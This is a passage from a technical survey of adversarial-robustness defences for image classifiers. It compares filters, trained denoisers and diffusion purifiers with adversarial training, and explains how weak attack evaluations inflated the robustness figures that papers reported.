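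Stalder and colleagues then added adversarial training and made the comparison that is missing for BFNet, training the same network with and without the preprocessor for the same number of epochs on the same amount of generated data. AutoAttack accuracy was 58.28% without the preprocessor and 67.24% with it. However, standard AutoAttack is unsuited to random defences. Under a version that averages over the noise, accuracy with the preprocessor was 62.36%, so more than half of the apparent nine-point gain came from using the unsuitable attack. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

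The remaining four points are the best evidence so far for combining a simple filter with adversarial training, but the filter may not be responsible for them. The adversarial training comparison has no version with noise alone, and noise produced most of the improvement in the earlier tests. The system also applies the filter 10 times per image in training and 50 times in use. Gradients can fade or become unstable over so many repetitions, so a stronger attack might reduce the 62.36%.

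### Thermometer encoding and ME-Net

Other fixed transforms did worse than adversarial training alone once attackers handled them correctly. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that show which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A change of 8/255 crosses a threshold for only about a third of pixel values, and the encoding removes the change from the others. The encoding also gives the attacker no useful derivative.

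Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack then known, up from a previous best of 50.00%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested the defence with BPDA, replacing each sudden step from zero to one with a ramp when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. The original tests had already given reason to doubt the white-box result, because attacks transferred from another model reduced accuracy much further, to 67%.

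ME-Net removes random pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. It treats the image as a table of numbers and looks for a table with few independent rows that fits the remaining pixels. This is meant to preserve the picture's overall structure while destroying a carefully arranged attack. The classifier trains on many rebuilt versions of each image, and at test time it receives one version, rebuilt after removing a new random set of pixels.

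*ME-Net* (2019) reported a gain over adversarial training alone under 1,000 steps of PGD with BPDA. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.8% with a ResNet-18 network and from 46.8% to 55.1% with a wider one. The paper also tested two attacks designed for ME-Net, but both were weaker than ordinary BPDA. None of these attacks averaged over the random masks.

Tramèr and colleagues obtained a trained model from ME-Net's developers and at first measured about the same accuracy, 50%. When they averaged each gradient over 40 masks, accuracy fell to 32%. The same network has more than 40% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone.

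| Defence with adversarial training | Original result | Re-test | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 79.2% | 30% | about 50% |
| ME-Net, ResNet-18 | 51.9% | 32% | over 40% |

The ME-Net figures in the table are for the faster of its reconstruction methods, which is the one that Tramèr and colleagues attacked.

Both defences did worse than the baseline because the attacks used in training were too weak, which is common when defenders combine such transforms with adversarial training. BFNet is less likely to have this problem because its filter is differentiable and deterministic.

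Tramèr and colleagues also used a version of ME-Net without adversarial training to separate the direct effect of preprocessing from its effect on training. When they attacked the classifier directly, with no masking or reconstruction, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary classifier would have fallen to zero. Training on damaged images had therefore made the classifier itself slightly robust. With the full preprocessing in place, accuracy was 15%. The reconstruction did very little, since its output was almost identical to the masked image.

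### Denoising inside the network

A filter can also act on a network's internal features. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Xie, Wu and colleagues observed that an attack too small to see in the pixels produces strong activity in irrelevant parts of the feature maps, the grids of numbers that the network's layers pass on. They added four denoising blocks to an ImageNet classifier, ResNet-152, and trained the whole network on PGD attacks.

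Each block filters a feature map, passes the result through a learned layer that mixes the feature channels (a 1×1 convolution), and adds the output to the unfiltered map, so the network can learn how much filtering to use. The best filter was non-local means, which replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions in the image. Unlike a bilateral filter, it can combine similar features from opposite corners of the image.

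The attacker had full knowledge of the network and a budget of 16/255, and aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label.

| PGD steps | ResNet-152 | With four denoising blocks | Same blocks without the 1×1 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 55.7% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 41.7% | 45.5% | 36.8% |
| 2,000 | 39.2% | 42.6% | – |

This comparison is much fairer than BFNet's because Xie and colleagues trained the baseline themselves, in the same way as the denoising network. The previous best published accuracy under ten-step PGD was 27.9%, with a different network. With their training method, a network smaller than ResNet-152 and without denoising blocks reached 49.7%. If they had compared only with the published result, they could have credited denoising with a gain of nearly 28 points, instead of the 3.2 points measured against their own baseline.

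The blocks add layers as well as filters, so Xie and colleagues tested two controls. One made the network deeper by adding four standard blocks. The other kept the 1×1 layers but removed the filtering, so it had exactly as many parameters as several of the denoising versions. In the white-box tests, every denoising version beat both controls, even the one that only averaged each feature with its neighbours. Extra capacity therefore doesn't fully explain the gain.

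Tests with black-box attacks measured the two effects. The attacks came from the five best entries in a 2017 competition. Their budget was 32/255, twice that used in training. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks.

| Network | Accuracy under all five attacks |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 43.1% |
| With four blocks, filtering removed | 44.1% |
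| With four local filters (mean, median or bilateral) | 43.6–44.4% |
| With four non-local filters, same number of parameters | 46.2% |
| With non-local filters after every residual block | 49.5% |

Extra layers without filtering added 1.0 point, and non-local filtering added another 2.1. Local filters, including the bilateral filter, were no better than the control. The HGD denoiser, which won the 2017 competition, scored 0.04% on this test.

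Even the non-local result may not be due to removing noise. Averaging over the whole image also lets the network combine information from distant places, which the control cannot do. Adding the blocks to the adversarially trained network raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 65.3%, almost as much as it raised accuracy under attack. In networks trained only on clean images, the blocks made no significant difference. The blocks may therefore have helped the network learn from difficult images in general.

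Filtering without the learned mixing layer left accuracy under 100 steps of PGD 4.9 points below that of the network with no blocks. When Xie and colleagues instead removed the connection that carries the unfiltered features past each block, training failed, so the network needed information that the filter removes.

The white-box results would probably be lower under current tests. Attacks aimed at a random label are easier to withstand than attacks that accept any wrong label, and PGD with one loss can miss adversarial examples. A better attack might remove the whole advantage, as with the feature-denoising model on RobustBench.

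### A wide first layer as a noise filter

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, tried to filter attacks with ordinary network parts. They enlarged the patterns learned by a classifier's first layer from 3×3 to 15×15 pixels, increased their number from 16 to 256, and added max pooling, which replaces each value with the largest one in a 5×5 window. They call the result an adversarial noise filter.

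Most of the tests used no adversarial training. With this layer, a small CIFAR-10 network had 55.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 12.4% for the original, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 83.1%. But the attack budget was 1/255, an eighth of the usual size, so these figures cannot be compared with RobustBench scores. The paper compares them with an adversarially trained version of the same network, which had only 36.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but was trained on one-step attacks, a weak form of adversarial training.

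An ablation helps to separate filtering from capacity. It measures accuracy under PGD, again at 1/255.

| Change to the first layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 27.2% |
| More patterns | 91.2% | 29.9% |
| Max pooling | 88.4% | 45.4% |
| Larger patterns | 85.7% | 45.5% |
| More and larger patterns | 86.6% | 40.1% |
| More patterns and max pooling | 89.7% | 49.9% |
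| Larger patterns and max pooling | 81.0% | 51.7% |
| All three | 83.1% | 59.9% |

Here too, capacity alone does not explain the gains in accuracy under attack. Adding patterns increases the layer's capacity but raised accuracy by less than three points, while max pooling, which has no parameters to learn, raised it by 18 points. Larger patterns achieved the same gain with more parameters.

Suresh and colleagues attribute the gain to denoising because the difference between clean and attacked features was smaller after the new layer. But they measure this difference relative to the brightness of the input image rather than the size of the features, so a layer that halved its outputs would appear twice as good at denoising without removing any of the attack.

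There are also signs that PGD did not work properly. In five of the seven comparisons with the new layer, which cover different networks and datasets, accuracy was higher under PGD than under the one-step attack. This never happened with the original layers. The differences are at most 1.3 points, but max pooling, which passes gradients only to the largest value in each window, may interfere with PGD.

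Only the ImageNet test combined the layer with adversarial training, using one-step attacks at 4/255. AutoAttack accuracy was 52.95% with the new layer and 1.05% without it. The gap is this large mainly because the baseline was so weak. It had 42.4% accuracy under one-step attacks, so it had learned to resist those and almost nothing else. By comparison, the ImageNet network that Singh and colleagues started from, before they changed its first layers, had 37.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. The new layer may have prevented one-step training from failing, which would be useful because such training takes little compute. But the test does not show that the layer improves robustness when adversarial training already works.

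### Filters chosen for each pixel

A single bilateral filter uses the same σ's everywhere in the image. In *AdvFilter*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict a separate filter for every pixel. The full system computes two filtered images, one suited to moderate attacks and the other to very weak or very strong ones, and blends them according to the predicted filters. They placed this system in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and a simpler version, with only one filtered image, in front of Xie and colleagues' feature-denoising network.

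| $l_\infty$ budget (pixel values 0 to 1) | ResNet-50 alone | With AdvFilter | Feature-denoising network alone | With simpler filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 62.8% | 61.4% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| 0.03 | 62.4% | 60.9% | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| 0.1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| 0.3 | 14.8% | 45.2% | 42.7% | 69.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 34.5% | 10.8% | 61.9% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that denoising and adversarial training complement each other. However, they computed the attacks on ordinary classifiers, so the attacker didn't know about the filter or the adversarial training. At an attack budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, these attacks hardly affected the adversarially trained networks, and adding a filter slightly lowered accuracy. The large gains came at budgets of 0.3 and 0.5, and at 0.5 an informed attacker could defeat any filter by turning every picture a uniform grey.

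## Denoising networks in front of an adversarially trained classifier

The filters of Huang and colleagues seemed to strengthen robust classifiers, but the attacker didn't know about the filters. Zhou and colleagues made a more informative comparison by attacking one adversarially trained classifier, first alone and then behind different trained denoisers. They attacked each combination with full knowledge of both the denoiser and the classifier.

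### One robust classifier, four denoisers

The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its output when the image is attacked. Two of the denoisers were APE-GAN and HGD. Attackers who knew about these denoisers had already defeated them when they were placed in front of classifiers without adversarial training.

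The third was the neural representation purifier (NRP), from *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). NRP learns to restore attacked images so that another network's internal features for the restored images resemble its features for clean ones. It trains against a critic network, much as a GAN's generator trains against a discriminator. It needs no labels, because the features provide the training signal. Its designers wanted one purifier that could protect many models, even ones with different tasks.

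The fourth, joint adversarial training based pre-processing (JATP), is the method that Zhou and colleagues designed themselves.

| Denoiser in front of the classifier | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| None | 44.1% |
| APE-GAN | 16.4% |
| HGD | 17.4% |
| NRP | 18.5% |
| JATP | 43.3% |

Each of the three older denoisers removed about 60% of the robustness gained from adversarial training. Gradient masking cannot explain these losses, because masking makes a defence look better than it is. AutoAttack is a reasonable test because all four denoisers are ordinary networks with usable gradients and no randomness.

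JATP avoided nearly all of the damage but did 0.8 points worse than the bare classifier. This gap is small but larger than the 0.07-point spread reported for that classifier.

### Why the older denoisers did harm

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the damage to training the denoiser on attacks computed against the classifier alone, which does not prepare it for an attacker who knows about the denoiser.

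When Zhou and colleagues instead trained denoisers on attacks against the whole system, robustness improved but did not fully recover. They attribute the remaining drop to the training loss, which did not account for the denoiser's vulnerability. A denoiser is a neural network, so a small change to its input can cause a large change in its output.

They measured this effect directly in one test, where the attacked images were at an $l_1$ distance of 7.51 from the originals and denoising increased the distance to 18.68. These are probably average changes per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, since the sum over a whole image would normally be much larger. If so, the attack used almost all of the usual limit of 8, and the denoised images differed from the originals by more than twice that limit on average. Adversarial training had not prepared the classifier for changes that large.

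### How JATP trains a denoiser

JATP keeps the classifier fixed and repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images and compute the classifier's internal features for them.
2. Attack the denoiser and classifier together, searching within the budget for changes that push the features of the denoised images as far as possible from the clean ones.
3. Denoise the attacked images and compute the loss.
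4. Update the denoiser to reduce the loss, then compute new attacks against the updated denoiser.

In outline, the denoiser's parameters φ solve

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(h(g_\phi(x')),\,h(x)\big)+\alpha\,\|g_\phi(x')-x\|\Big]$$

where x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked one from step 2, h gives the classifier's features, D measures the distance between two sets of features, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term is close to HGD's loss. The main difference is that HGD minimises it on a stored collection of attacked images, while JATP minimises it on the worst images that the attack can find for the current denoiser.

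The second term compares pixels. Without it, the denoiser could learn to produce strange images that only this classifier classifies correctly. Keeping the output close to a normal picture gives the denoiser a better chance of working with other classifiers.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant that updates the classifier along with the denoiser. On other robust classifiers, results with JATP were within a few points of those with no denoiser, and sometimes slightly higher.

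These experiments show no clear net benefit on the attacks used in training. A denoiser that returned every image unchanged would have scored 44.1% on the TRADES classifier, more than JATP did, and needed no training. Zhou and colleagues claim only that JATP reduces the harm denoisers do, and their results support that.

### The same comparison by other researchers

Croce and colleagues found the same pattern with denoisers designed by others. The table shows results from their study of test-time defences for four pairings of a denoiser with an adversarially trained classifier. One denoiser takes gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss summed over all labels. The other, AID-purifier, is guided by a trained attack detector. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

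| Denoiser | Images | Classifier alone | With denoiser, attack transferred from classifier | With denoiser, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-raising steps | CIFAR-10 | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Loss-raising steps | CIFAR-10, weaker classifier | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| AID-purifier | CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| AID-purifier | House numbers | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

Every pairing seems to gain at least six points under attacks transferred from the bare classifier. Under the strongest attack, the first two pairings gain nothing, the third loses five points, and only the house-number classifier, which was unusually weak, benefits.

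The oblivious test overstates the improvement most where there is the most room for an apparent gain. For the house numbers, it shows an improvement of more than 50 points, while the real improvement is at most 19.

### Adversarially trained autoencoders

A defender may instead train a denoiser to avoid retraining the classifier. Adversarial training has to be repeated for every new classifier, and some classifiers cannot be retrained at all, for example because a supplier keeps the weights private. In 2019, two groups therefore adversarially trained an autoencoder in front of the classifier rather than the classifier itself. They used classifiers that had not been adversarially trained, so their results show whether a denoiser can replace adversarial training of the classifier, but not whether it can make an adversarially trained classifier more robust.

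Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) called their version AdvAE in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*. They froze the classifier and trained the autoencoder on PGD attacks freshly computed against the whole system. On CIFAR-10, they added a term that rewards the autoencoder for reproducing clean images, because accuracy on clean images fell without it. The autoencoder was a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail past its compressed middle layers.

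The baseline was the same kind of classifier with adversarial training and no autoencoder. Li and colleagues also trained HGD for comparison. They attacked every system on 1,000 test images, with full knowledge of the system.

| Defence | Digits, clean | Digits, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAE | 99.1% | 94.8% | 63.5% | 43.6% |
| HGD | 98.3% | 1.3% | 83.3% | 9.7% |
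| Adversarial training, no denoiser | 99.5% | 97.2% | 71.1% | 48.2% |

The gap between AdvAE and HGD supports Zhou and colleagues' diagnosis. Both put a denoiser in front of a frozen classifier, but HGD's is trained on stored attacks and AdvAE's on attacks against the current system. Their losses also differ, so the choice of attacks may not explain the whole gap.

AdvAE was still worse than adversarial training on all four measures. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 4.6 points lower under attack and 7.6 points lower on clean images. Li and colleagues call its CIFAR-10 robustness on a par with adversarial training, which is generous, especially as they used the same PGD settings for testing as for training. Against an oblivious PGD attack, AdvAE had 62.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as on clean images, so that test would have hidden 19 points of vulnerability.

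They also ran a Carlini–Wagner $l_2$ attack on CIFAR-10, which reduced accuracy to 0.2% for AdvAE and 0.0% for adversarial training. They concluded that training on $l_\infty$ attacks gives no protection against $l_2$ attacks on such images. That conclusion is too strong, because they state no limit on the size of the $l_2$ changes, and an attacker without a limit can defeat any classifier. Croce and Hein's $l_\infty$-trained network kept 59.8% accuracy against $l_2$ changes limited to 0.5.

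Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder to protect three classifiers. At intervals during training, they picked one of the classifiers at random, attacked it through the autoencoder with PGD, and updated only the autoencoder. For comparison, they adversarially trained each classifier separately. They tested on CIFAR-10 using 20-step PGD at 8/255 with ten random restarts.

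| Classifier | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, autoencoder | PGD, adversarial training | PGD, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.5% | 80.1% | 45.9% | 45.3% |
| VGG-19 | 72.0% | 78.2% | 39.7% | 42.9% |
| Small five-layer network | 69.5% | 79.6% | 36.4% | 45.2% |

Adding the autoencoder improved the weakest classifier a lot but barely changed the strongest. The results with the autoencoder are nearly the same whichever classifier follows it, so it probably did much of the classifying itself. A five-layer network with a U-Net in front is also much larger than the network it was compared with, and adversarial training works better on larger networks. The paper's summary reports average gains on CIFAR-10 of 8.2 points on clean images and 6.2 under attack, but the gains for the three classifiers in the table average only 5.0 and 3.8.

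Results on simpler images support the same conclusion. When Vaishnavi and colleagues trained the autoencoder only to make the classifier answer correctly, the digits it produced became unrecognisable to people. The classifier used in training still reached 99.1% accuracy on clean images and 90.4% under PGD. A new classifier behind the same autoencoder reached only 28.8% and 11.9%, because the autoencoder had learned to encode images for one particular classifier rather than to clean them.

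Adding a pixel-by-pixel reconstruction loss made the code readable again. The new classifier then had 98.1% clean accuracy and 85.3% under PGD, although neither it nor the autoencoder had been trained for use with the other. With its own adversarial training, the classifier had 71.8% under PGD. But the method did not carry over to harder images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, the new classifier had 49.7% accuracy under PGD behind the autoencoder and 61.3% with its own adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the protection did not transfer at all.

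Under a Carlini–Wagner $l_2$ attack, which training had not included, the autoencoder with both losses had 74.4% accuracy on the digits, compared with 52.1% for the adversarially trained classifier. On the clothes, the figures were 69.4% and 49.4%. The reconstruction loss seems to be responsible, because an autoencoder trained on the clothes with that loss alone had 55.7% accuracy under the $l_2$ attack, but only 21.9% under PGD.

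These gains are less certain than they look. On both sets of images, the attack counted as successful only if the change had an $l_2$ length below 3, but it was set to give a fixed, heavy weight to fooling the classifier and little to keeping the change short. It could therefore return a change that was too long even when one within the limit would have fooled the classifier, and the image would then be counted as robust. A PGD attack confined to the $l_2$ limit would have been a better test.

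### AToP: fine-tuning a generative denoiser

An autoencoder trained from scratch on attacks may learn little except those attacks. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, instead took a generative model that had already learned to repair damaged images and fine-tuned it adversarially. They used an ordinary classifier and kept it fixed.

AToP damages each image on purpose before repairing it, in the hope of destroying the attack along with part of the picture. Lin and colleagues tried three kinds of damage:

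- **Masking** hides about a quarter of the image in small random patches.
- **Noise and masking** first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.
- **Repeated masking** adds noise, then hides a different quarter of the image in each of four passes. The final image consists only of pixels that the model filled in, so none comes directly from the attacker.

The repair model is either a GAN built to fill in missing parts of pictures or a masked autoencoder. If t is the random damage, g the repair model and f the classifier, the fine-tuning loss is

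$$L = L_{\text{gen}}(x') + \lambda\,\max_{\delta}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\ f(g(t(x+\delta)))\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

The first term is the generative model's original loss, applied to the attacked image x′ = x + δ, and the second is the classification error under attack. For the GAN, the first term includes a comparison of the repaired image with x′ rather than the clean image x, so only the classification term directly trains the model to remove the attack. Lin and colleagues approximated the worst δ with a one-step attack.

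They measured the effect of the fine-tuning by running AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with EOT to average over the random damage. The classifier was a WideResNet-28-10.

| Repair model | $l_\infty$ 8/255, before | $l_\infty$ 8/255, after | $l_2$ 0.5, before | $l_2$ 0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 44.7% | 59.2% | 45.1% | 65.4% |
| GAN | 59.6% | 72.9% | 63.7% | 80.5% |

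These gains of 13 to 20 points come from fine-tuning the denoiser, not from putting a denoiser in front of a robust classifier. Lin and colleagues also compared the GAN system with published adversarially trained networks of the same design. The best of these networks had 65.2% accuracy under $l_\infty$ attack. With a larger classifier, AToP reached 76.4%, which would beat the 2026 leaders if the attack were equally strong against both kinds of defence.

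*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), a later paper from the group behind AToP, reports that purifiers do better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with EOT. It notes that defences are usually judged by their worst result. The paper compared other purifiers, but AToP is also randomised, so AutoAttack alone is probably not enough to judge it either.

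AToP's ablations give reason for caution. They used a smaller ResNet-18 classifier and the BPDA attack, which replaced the repair model's gradient with that of the identity function.

| Damage, after fine-tuning | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 93.4% | 92.0% | 36.7% | 39.5% |
| Noise and masking | 90.0% | 89.8% | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| Repeated masking | 80.0% | 70.9% | 72.1% | 73.4% |

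With masking alone, the system learned to withstand the one-step attack used in training but was much less robust to stronger ones. With repeated masking, the one-step attack was more effective than 1,000 steps of PGD. The 84.4% in the middle row is also hard to believe, since AutoAttack cut a larger classifier's accuracy to 72.9% with the same kind of damage. The identity is a poor approximation of the gradient of a network that redraws parts of the image.

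Another ablation used PGD with EOT and a larger $l_2$ budget of 1.0. With noise and masking, accuracy under a 20-step attack was 63.1% before adversarial fine-tuning of the denoiser and 68.8% after it. Most of the measured robustness was therefore present before fine-tuning.

Lin and colleagues put AToP in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They report higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy for the combination, but show the results only in a chart. The paper discusses this comparison only briefly, although it matters most for deciding whether a denoiser adds to adversarial training.

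### Reported gains on robust classifiers

Other papers report that a purifier helps an adversarially trained classifier. In *LightPure* (2024), which describes a fast purifier for mobile phones, combining the two slightly increased robustness and slightly reduced clean accuracy. However, the comparison used a grey-box attacker, who lacks full knowledge of the system, and Croce and colleagues' tests show that such a gain can easily disappear.

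*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports the strongest counter-example to Zhou and colleagues' finding. Its purifier moves the image in a direction that gives equal weight to a diffusion model and the classifier. It raised an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy from 70.90% to 77.15%. A six-point gain over such a strong baseline would be important if it were real.

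But the test used only one attack, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. That loss failed against the earlier defence that raised the classifier's confidence in its first answer, and it may fail in a similar way against a purifier that follows the classifier's own signal. Until someone attacks the purifier with other losses and transferred images, the 77.15% is weak evidence compared with results obtained with several attacks.

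### Fine-tuned purifiers since AToP

Later work has mostly kept AToP's design but replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. Lin and colleagues had tried this and found it too slow. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes with a diffusion model and 62 seconds with the GAN.

*ADBM* (2024) fine-tunes a diffusion model on adversarial noise computed with a fixed classifier. Leaving the classifier out of that computation made the denoiser less robust. The denoiser transferred to other classifiers much better than the 2019 autoencoders did. After training with one large CIFAR-10 classifier, it protected a smaller one and a vision transformer about as well as denoisers trained for them. This may be because a diffusion model has already learned what images look like, so it is less likely to learn signals that only one classifier can use.

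*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) proposes a similar method, ADDT, which alternates between computing attacks guided by the classifier and training the diffusion model on them. The paper also finds that ordinary diffusion purifiers get much of their robustness from random numbers that the attacker cannot see. It is unclear whether fine-tuning removes that dependence. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports that, under an attack that faces no randomness, ADDT raised one diffusion purifier's accuracy from 4.98% to 39.16%, but another's only from 16.8% to 17.09%.

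The choice of attack is still unsettled in 2026. *AMRM-Pure* cites several studies that found AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and one that found PGD with EOT more effective. It then uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, for its comparison with adversarial training, arguing that this is fair to both. The comparison is fair only if AutoAttack works equally well on both defences, and the cited studies suggest it works less well on purifiers.

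## Diffusion models as denoisers

Most purifiers published since 2022 put a diffusion model in front of the classifier. They largely follow DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure needs no adversarial examples for training, because both the diffusion model and the classifier learn from clean images. Researchers have attacked it more often than any other purifier, so its results show how much measured robustness depends on the test.

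### How DiffPure works

To make a picture, a diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure starts from a noisy version of the input instead:

1. Add random noise to the image, up to a chosen time t between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise).
2. Run the learned reverse process from t back to 0. On CIFAR-10 this takes about 100 small steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.
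3. Give the result to the classifier.

The first step takes a single calculation:

$$x(t)=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;\epsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

Here $x_a$ is the attacked image, ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1 for every pixel value, and β sets how fast the noise builds up. For $l_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t = 0.1, which makes α about 0.90 with the usual noise schedule. Relative to an image with values from 0 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.17, more than five times the 8/255 an attacker may add to any value.

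Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become steadily more alike as noise is added, but their theorem doesn't give the rate. At t = 0.1, anyone who knew the direction of the attack could still easily detect it. A full-budget $l_\infty$ attack has an $l_2$ length of 1.74, while the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of only 0.17, so the attack shifts the noisy image by about ten standard deviations in its own direction. DiffPure therefore works only if the diffusion model removes the attack along with the noise.

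A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the length of the attack plus two terms that grow with t. *ADBM* points out that this bound is never smaller than the attack, so it cannot guarantee that purification removes any of the attack.

### How much noise to add

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes the trade-off in choosing t. Too much noise destroys the picture's content, and too little leaves some of the attack in place. *ADBM* measured this trade-off for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, using a five-step version of the reverse process. The full noise schedule has 1,000 steps, so 100 steps correspond to t = 0.1.

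| Noise steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $l_\infty$ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.4% | 42.2% |
| 120 | 91.0% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 89.8% | 47.9% |
| 150 | 87.9% | 49.0% |

In this range, robust accuracy rises by about one and a half points for each point of clean accuracy lost. But Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tried between 30 and 300 noise steps and found that robust accuracy rose until about 200 and then fell.

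In tests by Nie and colleagues, the best t also varied with the kind of attack, so tuning DiffPure requires an assumption about the attack, even though training it does not.

### One defence, several tests

To attack DiffPure properly, an attacker has to compute a gradient through the whole reverse process, which runs a large network about 100 times. Storing every intermediate result takes more memory than a graphics card has. The tests in the table differ mainly in how they handled this problem. All of them used CIFAR-10 with an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and averaged gradients over random runs (EOT).

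| Test | Attack | Gradient through the denoiser | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | Replaced by a simpler one | 81.4% | – |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Shortened reverse process | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| *ADBM* | PGD | Exact | – | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten runs | AutoAttack | Exact, with coding errors fixed | – | 39.5% |
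| Kassis and colleagues, any error counts | AutoAttack | Exact, with coding errors fixed | – | 17.2% |

The 81.4% figure is for the smaller classifier, while 71.3%, 51.1% and 45.8% are for the larger one, though people often quote all four as if they described one system. The decline occurs in both classifiers.

BPDA gives the attacker no information about how the diffusion model's output changes when the image changes. For a stronger test, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the purification process and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately the computer solves the equation.

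Lee and Kim showed that the adjoint method's gradient was not accurate enough. They used a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the gradient fits in memory. With the smaller classifier, PGD left DiffPure with 74.4% accuracy using the adjoint gradient and 46.8% using the surrogate gradient. AutoAttack with the surrogate gradient left 63.6%, almost 17 points more than PGD. The original test had therefore used both a poor gradient and an attack that works badly on random defences.

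The surrogate still differs from the defence a user would run. *ADBM* describes an attack that computes the exact gradient by checkpointing, which stores only the intermediate images and recomputes the rest when needed. With 200 PGD steps, 20 random runs per step and 100 denoising steps per run, the attack calls the network 400,000 times per image. Doubling the runs or PGD steps changed the result by less than half a point, so more computation would have gained little. An earlier attack that also used exact gradients, but too few steps or runs, had left DiffPure with 53.5% accuracy.

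This last correction is less certain than the one before it. Each test used 512 randomly chosen images, which gives a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for some of the drop from 51.1% to 45.8%.

The better tests reversed the original ranking. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with the best adversarially trained networks of the same design that used no extra data. They reported that DiffPure won by 5.4 points with the smaller classifier and 4.7 with the larger. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best adversarially trained networks of the larger design were about 70% accurate under PGD and 66.6% under AutoAttack, at least 15 points above DiffPure.

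Lee and Kim also built their own purifier, which repeats the noising and denoising eight times, using less noise at first and more later. Its accuracy under PGD with EOT was 55.8% with the smaller classifier and 56.9% with the larger. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for the best of three adversarially trained networks of the same design. But the ImageNet attack used only 20 steps, a tenth as many as on CIFAR-10.

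### DiffPure in front of a robust classifier

Nie and colleagues also put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier and reported higher robust accuracy than with either defence alone. They used the adjoint method for this test too, which weakened the attack on the combination but not the attack on the classifier alone.

Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with their own attack on two adversarially trained classifiers. One used TRADES, and the stronger one used generated training images. The table also gives their results for an ordinary classifier as a range, because they ran the reverse process in two ways.

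| Noise steps | Ordinary classifier | TRADES classifier | Stronger robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | about 0% | 55.3% | 69.0% |
| 100 | 37.2–44.8% | 54.0% | 58.2% |
| 200 | 50.4–51.3% | 51.5% | 53.0% |

DiffPure lowered the accuracy of both robust classifiers, and more noise lowered it further. The stronger classifier lost 16 points. With 200 noise steps, the accuracies of all three classifiers were within three points of each other, so nearly all the benefit of adversarial training was gone.

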